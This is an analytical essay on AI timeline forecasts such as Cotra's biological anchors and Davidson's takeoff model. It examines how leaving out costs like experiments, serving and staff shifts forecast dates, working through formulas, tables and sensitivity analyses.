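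Unrecorded spending can have the same effect. When a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, an estimate of the small model's final run leaves out the computation used to produce the larger model. Some of the progress that Cotra and Davidson failed to predict, and that outsiders attributed to algorithms, may therefore have come from this spending.

### Dissent from the review

Alexander argues that correcting one or two inputs turns Cotra's 2020 model into a useful forecast. His evidence is that the corrected date of 2030 "matches the current vibes". This compares the model with what people believe in 2026, and their beliefs may be wrong. Many of those people also rely on the same estimates of compute and algorithmic progress, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

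A more skeptical explanation of Cotra's error is that 2050 seemed like a reasonable answer in 2020, and that if Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, Cotra would have chosen more conservative values elsewhere to stay near that date. This is hard to test. Alexander acknowledges that several smaller errors went in the same direction as the large one, which fits this explanation but could also be chance. However, Cotra openly described the algorithmic estimate as the least researched part of the model, and moved the median to 2040 within two years.

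The tournament gives clearer evidence that people don't always derive their dates from their estimates of the inputs. Its superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance that world output would grow more than 15% in some year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100, which is inconsistent because the later deadline includes all the years before the earlier one. Putting their answers on spending, chip prices and algorithms into Cotra's model also produces a much higher probability than they gave, so correcting those answers might not have changed their overall view.

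A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a post disputing the review, praises the AI 2027 team for being open about the limits of its approach. The commenter's own report focused on a flowchart of possible pathways and how to respond to different events, a kind of plan that depends less on any one date.

Forecasters still tend to underestimate progress, even with better data. Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey, then published new predictions on January 14, 2026. By March, Cotra wrote in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that the software engineering predictions already felt "much too conservative".

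## How much omitted costs change a forecast

Cotra's largest error was in a growth rate, the speed of algorithmic progress. Leaving out a cost usually isn't an error in a growth rate, and it often distorts a forecast less. A forecaster who omits the cost of the experiments behind a training run overestimates what a budget can buy, but a growing budget may cover the full cost within a year or two.

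Suppose a milestone needs R units of effective compute. A developer can afford E units today, and g times as many each year. Then

years to wait = ln(R ÷ E) ÷ ln(g)

If the true cost is k times the estimate, the same money buys only E ÷ k, and the wait grows by

slip = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

The slip doesn't depend on R, so an omission of constant size delays a near milestone as much as a distant one. The slip is shorter when effective compute grows faster. A tenfold omission adds 1.8 years at 3.6-fold yearly growth, the rate that Astral Codex Ten says Cotra and Davidson expected, and about one year at the actual 10.7-fold.

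Cotra's report allowed for some of these costs, so its omission was smaller than tenfold. It assumed that a whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as its final run, or about 4.5 times at the geometric mean. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025. If its final runs took 10% to 23% of its research compute, this spending was 8 to 18 times the cost of those runs. Cotra's middle value of 4.5 would then be too low by a factor of 1.8 to 4, which moves the date by 7 to 18 months at Cotra's growth rates. The lower end is more plausible because OpenAI's budget also paid for research that a single project wouldn't need.

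When growth isn't constant, the formula's result depends on which growth rate it uses. In Cotra's model, growth slows over time, and the rate to use is the one around the milestone. In Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), growth instead depends partly on what AI can already do. A developer with a tenth of the expected compute then has to make up the shortfall at the slow early rate, before AI speeds up the research. Very fast growth near full automation therefore doesn't shrink the slip much.

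Forecast dates depend on the logarithm of cost, which reduces the effect of cost errors. If training costs 20% more than a forecaster assumed, the date moves by about a month at recent growth rates. The logarithm doesn't reduce errors in forecast quantities, so if an agent-hour costs 20% more, a fixed budget buys 17% fewer hours.

### When the omitted cost grows

Suppose a developer's total spending triples each year while the final run's share of it falls by a fifth. Spending on the run then grows by a factor of

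3 × 0.8 = 2.4 a year

With chips improving 1.49-fold and algorithms threefold, effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year. A forecaster who assumes a constant share expects 13.4-fold growth. Starting from a share of 10%, the error builds up like this:

| Years from now | Final run's share of spending | Overestimate of the run's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1.25 times |
| 3 | 5.1% | 2.0 times |
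| 5 | 3.3% | 3.1 times |
| 10 | 1.1% | 9.3 times |

The delay is now proportional to the length of the forecast. It is 9% of that length, which adds less than six months to a five-year forecast and almost two years to a 20-year forecast. If algorithms stopped improving, the delay would be 18%.

A yearly fall of a fifth is a realistic guess. Epoch AI describes OpenAI's 2026 compute commitments as roughly triple its 2025 budget, while the amortized cost of the largest runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Dividing 2.4 by 3 gives a fall of a fifth, but this mixes one company's plan for one year with a decade of data from the whole industry.

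Money moved from final training runs to experiments still contributes to progress if the experiments improve algorithms. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues work out when shifting compute between the two leaves the growth of time horizons unchanged. This happens, for example, when the compute is already split in proportion to the returns from each, which is a nearly even split if the return to experiments is 0.95 times the return to training.

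Whitfill and colleagues find this condition plausible, but it's hard to reconcile with the final-run share of about a tenth that they assume in another appendix. In the example above, horizons would grow about 7% more slowly than research compute alone suggests. With an even starting split, the slowdown would be less than 2%. The same equation also implies that a developer giving a tenth of its compute to final runs should give them far more, so either developers are allocating their compute badly or the equation undervalues experiments.

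### When spending reaches a ceiling

A developer that can't raise its budget has to wait for better chips and algorithms to make a training run affordable. Suppose investors won't fund more than $200 billion of compute a year, and a milestone needs a final run that costs $50 billion. If final runs get half of the budget, the developer can afford it today. If they get 5%, the developer can spend only $10 billion, so it has to wait until the run costs a fifth as much. That takes 13 months if chips improve 1.49-fold a year and algorithms threefold, but four years if only chips improve.

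The table shows how the slip lengthens as sources of growth run out. The last three rows use the growth rates and limits in Cotra's model.

| What is still growing | Yearly growth | Slip if k = 2 | Slip if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, at recent rates | 10.7-fold | 3.5 months | 1.0 year |
| Everything, at Cotra's rates | 2.6-fold | 9 months | 2.4 years |
| Chip performance per dollar and GDP | 1.36-fold | 2.3 years | 7.5 years |
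| GDP only | 1.03-fold | 23 years | 78 years |

In Cotra's model, the median requirement under the medium-horizon anchor becomes affordable around 2045. If omitted costs make the true cost ten times higher, that date moves to about 2051. The delay is six years instead of 2.4 because spending and algorithms reach their limits between those dates.

If chips and algorithms have limits too, the milestone may never arrive. This happens when

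R > (spending ceiling ÷ k) × best possible FLOP per dollar × best possible algorithmic efficiency

Cotra's spending ceiling keeps rising with GDP, so it always reaches the required amount eventually, but this takes 78 years even though the forecaster thought the money was already available. With a fixed ceiling, a milestone that looked just affordable could become impossible once the omitted costs are included.

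### A final run at 5% of the budget

John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model contains a real example of this. In its central scenario, developers train the best models of 2027 in data centers that cost about $10 billion to build. Crox considered this easily affordable, since Google had spent $47 billion on research and development in the year to June 2024.

In the comments, Crox agreed that the data centers would very likely cost more. He pointed out that GPT-4.5's training had cost an estimated $400 million, while OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. A single training run might therefore take about 5% of a developer's compute budget, whereas he had pictured closer to 50%.

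Crox thought the lower share partly supported his predictions, because developers could spend far more on data centers than in the scenario and the training run could still be about as large as he had forecast. But he conceded that he could no longer use the model's cost figures to show that the scenario was affordable, because a developer's total compute costs would be much higher than the stated cost of training.

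If the run needs $10 billion of data centers and takes half of the developer's computing, the developer needs $20 billion of data centers in total. If the run takes only 5%, the total is $200 billion, more than four times the Google budget that Crox used for comparison, so that budget is no longer evidence for the scenario. The scenario is still possible, because OpenAI's plans for 2027 imply about $380 billion of new data centers, and developers can therefore apparently obtain computing on that scale.

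Crox had also manually slowed the growth of compute in his forecast, partly because he doubted that companies would each spend close to $1 trillion unless advanced AI seemed very near. With spending growing 2.5-fold a year, a total ten times higher reaches any such ceiling two and a half years sooner, so his slowdown may start too late.

A developer that uses a low share of its compute for the final training run can also enlarge that run without spending more. Raising the share from 5% to 50% would give the run ten times as much compute. That would take chips away from experiments and customers, so a developer could do it for one important run but probably not every year.

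### How large each omission is

The next table gives estimates of k for each cost when a forecaster leaves out only that cost. The delays assume 10.7-fold growth and would be 85% longer at 3.6-fold growth. Any of these costs can cause a much longer delay once total spending reaches a ceiling.

| Omitted cost | Case | k | Slip | Measured or guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Growing | 4–10 | 7–12 months | Two budgets measured, final runs estimated |
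| Serving | Growing | 1.6–3.4 | 2–6 months | Measured at OpenAI for 2025, guessed at Anthropic for 2026 |
| Staff | Constant | 1.4–2.0 | 2–3 months | Partly guessed, from lists of contributors |
| Data and environments | Constant | 1.3 | 1 month | Guessed |
| Chip lifetime | Constant | 0.8–1.5 | 1 month earlier to 2 months later | Guessed |
| Short-term rental premium | Constant | 1.2 | 1 month | Guessed from two quarters of accounts |
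| Cost of capital | Ceiling | 1.2–1.3 | 1 month, or far more if lenders refuse | Interest rates measured on one deal |
| Internal agents | Growing | 1.005–1.4 | Up to 2 months | Use per researcher measured, headcount and growth guessed |

Among the omitted costs, only experiments can plausibly move a forecast date by a year at recent growth rates. If final runs took 10% to 23% of OpenAI's research compute in 2025, they made up about 3% to 7% of its total spending that year. A forecaster who mistook that total for the cost of one final run would overestimate the run's cost by a factor of 14 to 32. Even that extreme error would move the date by only 13 to 18 months if growth is 10.7-fold a year, or by two to three years if it is 3.6-fold.

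The figure for experiments is less certain than the budgets behind it. Denain and Wu's highest final-run share, 23%, is for MiniMax, but about 40% of the company's final-run spending went to a single video model whose cost they guessed. Leaving out the video models lowers MiniMax's share to 12%, with a 90% interval of 6% to 24%. They also compared each year of spending with the models released in a window one quarter later, since developers pay for a model before they release it. For a developer whose spending grows fourfold a year, shifting that window by another quarter would change the share by a factor of 1.4.

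Unlike the other costs, serving also brings in money. Anthropic earned $1.72 for each dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. A forecaster who starts from total compute spending has to subtract serving costs to find what is left for research. If the forecast instead starts from investors' money and ignores customers, it omits both the cost of serving them and the revenue they bring in, so the research budget could turn out larger than forecast.

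The size of the staff omission depends on the figure the forecast starts from. A compute bill already excludes staff pay, so k is 1. If the forecast starts from a company's total expenses, the forecaster has to remove staff pay, which isn't always possible. Epoch AI, for example, couldn't separate it from Anthropic's other expenses.

Omitting data costs could even matter less over time. If the industry's payments to data vendors grew tenfold between 2026 and 2030, they would grow 1.8-fold a year, more slowly than the compute budgets of OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing. But those payments don't include what developers spend on their own work on environments, and nobody has published a figure for that.

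Internal agents use about 0.5% of OpenAI's compute budget now, but six more monthly doublings would raise that to about 30%. Even then, the effect on the forecast date would be unclear, because the agents may speed up research more than their chips would have in other uses.

The range for the cost of capital comes from repaying the price of the chips over five years at 5.75% to 8.5% interest, which adds 18% to 27% to that price. This omission is modest and constant, but if lenders stopped lending, the ceiling itself would fall, so the table puts this cost in a different case.

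### Which inputs move the published models

Published sensitivity analyses have mostly tested growth rates and compute requirements, which affect forecasts more than any single row of that table. Hadshar reran Cotra's model with the superforecasters' median answers and with the favorable and unfavorable ends of their ranges.

| Inputs | Affordable by 2050 | Affordable by 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
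| Cotra, 2020 | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, favorable end | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, unfavorable end | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Growth in spending made the most difference to the forecast, followed by the fall in chip prices. The superforecasters' starting cost of $35 million was 29 times lower than Cotra's, which has the same effect as omitting a constant share of costs every year. Their slower spending growth widened the gap by a further factor of about 64 by 2050. Experts on catastrophic risks gave inputs about ten times closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were, but these led to similar probabilities, except for a 51% chance by 2050 at the favorable end.

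Hadshar lengthened the superforecasters' halving time for algorithmic progress from 1.6 to 2.7 years, to reflect Cotra's view that general abilities improve more slowly than image recognition. The results changed surprisingly little, probably because Cotra capped the total gain from algorithms, so a slower rate only delayed when algorithms reached the cap.

The tournament had no question about the compute required, and Hadshar warned that Cotra's model is very sensitive to this input. Marius Hobbhahn changed Cotra's estimates of the compute required and of several other inputs in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022).

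| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess | Hobbhahn's aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency doubles every | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1–1.3 years |
| FLOP per dollar doubles every | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Model's computation relative to a brain's | 10 times | 0.3 times | 0.1 times |
| Median date | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 |

He also moved weight away from the evolution and genome anchors. Because he changed all the inputs together, the table can't show how much each one contributed, but the slip formula gives a rough idea. His best guess of the computation needed for the same task is 1/32 of Cotra's. That moves the forecast 3.6 years earlier at Cotra's early growth rate, and 11 years earlier at the slower rate after spending and algorithms have reached their limits. Cotra's median falls in the slower period, so the lower requirement probably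 accounts for much of the change.

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a simulation that runs Davidson's model on 10,000 sets of inputs, along with a "superficial sensitivity analysis". In the results, given in *Monte Carlo analysis*, full automation happens before mid-2029 in 10% of samples, before 2043 in half and before 2070 in 80%. In 11%, it doesn't happen by 2100. A delay of one or two years from an omitted cost is small compared with that spread.

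Davidson also explains why the median transition takes three years in the simulation but five with his best-guess inputs. Ruling out very large gaps between 20% and 100% automation shortens the transition by about one year, and allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work shortens it by another. Neither change involves chip prices. Crox similarly found that raising the growth of semiconductor spending in the later part of the model from 19% to 40% a year sped up the transition by only about four months.

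The more recent AI Futures Model also seems to depend on an input that isn't a cost, namely how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon becomes. A commenter replying to titotal, a critic of AI 2027's forecasts, called this parameter crucial. Money affects that model mainly by changing how quickly doublings happen, and the parameter determines how many are worth buying.

According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model and *GATE* both take their compute requirement from the same method as biological anchors. These analyses are therefore not fully independent evidence about what matters in a forecast. If that method is wrong, varying the other inputs won't reveal the error.

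### Single numbers in place of ranges

Hobbhahn also thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used fixed values for how quickly chips got cheaper and algorithms improved. He wanted distributions that change over time.

An invented example shows what a fixed value hides. Suppose a milestone needs a million times today's effective compute.

| Yearly growth | Wait | Wait with a tenfold omission |
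|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 19.9 years | 23.3 years |
| 3.6-fold | 10.8 years | 12.6 years |
| 10.7-fold | 5.8 years | 6.8 years |

A forecaster who uses only the middle rate sees no chance of reaching the milestone within eight years. If the three rates are equally likely, the chance is one in three. The omission also widens the range, because it adds 3.3 years to the slowest case and only one year to the fastest.

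Astral Codex Ten notes that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of a date as early as today's median forecast. Using distributions for the growth rates might have prevented this, and a formal sensitivity analysis could then have identified algorithmic progress as an input that deserved more research.

Distributions may not have helped much, however. Davidson's simulation varied the growth rates and still gave only about a 10% chance of full automation by 2030, close to the 8% that Cotra's model gave for affordable training by then. Its ranges were centered on a rate of algorithmic progress that turned out to be too low. Hobbhahn himself made this kind of error when he predicted that chips would improve more slowly than Cotra expected. He later explained that he had relied on their speed at 32-bit precision, while AI developers use lower precision, at which chips had improved faster.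 A range around his original number would still have been based on 32-bit speed.

### When omissions cancel

Defenders of cost-based forecasts can reply that a model fitted to past spending already includes the missing costs. Suppose a forecaster relates time horizons to a developer's whole research budget, and final runs always get a tenth of it. Then

log horizon = a + b × log(0.1 × budget) = (a + b × log 0.1) + b × log(budget)

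The forecaster doesn't know about the 0.1, but it changes only the constant, and fitting the line to past data sets the constant correctly. So the forecast for next year's budget is the same as if the forecaster had known the cost of every final run.

On Whitfill and colleagues' chart of OpenAI's compute, the projection starts from a different level than the historical trend. They explain that this doesn't matter because their horizon forecast depends only on the slope. The same reasoning applies to part of Crox's update, which took its growth in training compute from measurements of past runs. His growth rate remains correct if final runs stay the same small share of a growing budget.

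Omitting costs can leave a forecast unchanged even when the final run's share of the budget is shrinking, provided spending and the share both keep changing at their old rates. In the earlier example, the budget tripled each year while spending on the final run grew 2.4-fold. A line fitted to those years would already account for the shrinking share.

The reply fails when budget growth slows and the final run's share of the budget keeps falling. If the budget grows only 1.5-fold a year, the fitted line implies that spending on the final run grows 1.38-fold a year. With the share still falling by a fifth each year, that spending actually grows 1.2-fold. After four years, the forecaster expects a run that costs 3.6 times as much as today's, but the developer can pay for one that costs only 2.1 times as much. This is a serious weakness because forecasters often use these models to predict the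 effect of a slowdown.

Calibration also can't correct for omitted costs when part of the forecast comes from outside the fitted data. Cotra's anchors are amounts of computation derived from biology, so a forecaster who uses them needs the true cost of buying that much computation. Similarly, a forecaster who compares a spending ceiling with the price of a final training run has to know what else the money must cover.

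A forecast must also define past and future spending the same way. If Anthropic's move to leasing equipment slows the growth of its reported compute expense, a model fitted to the old figures would predict slower gains in capability only because the accounting had changed.
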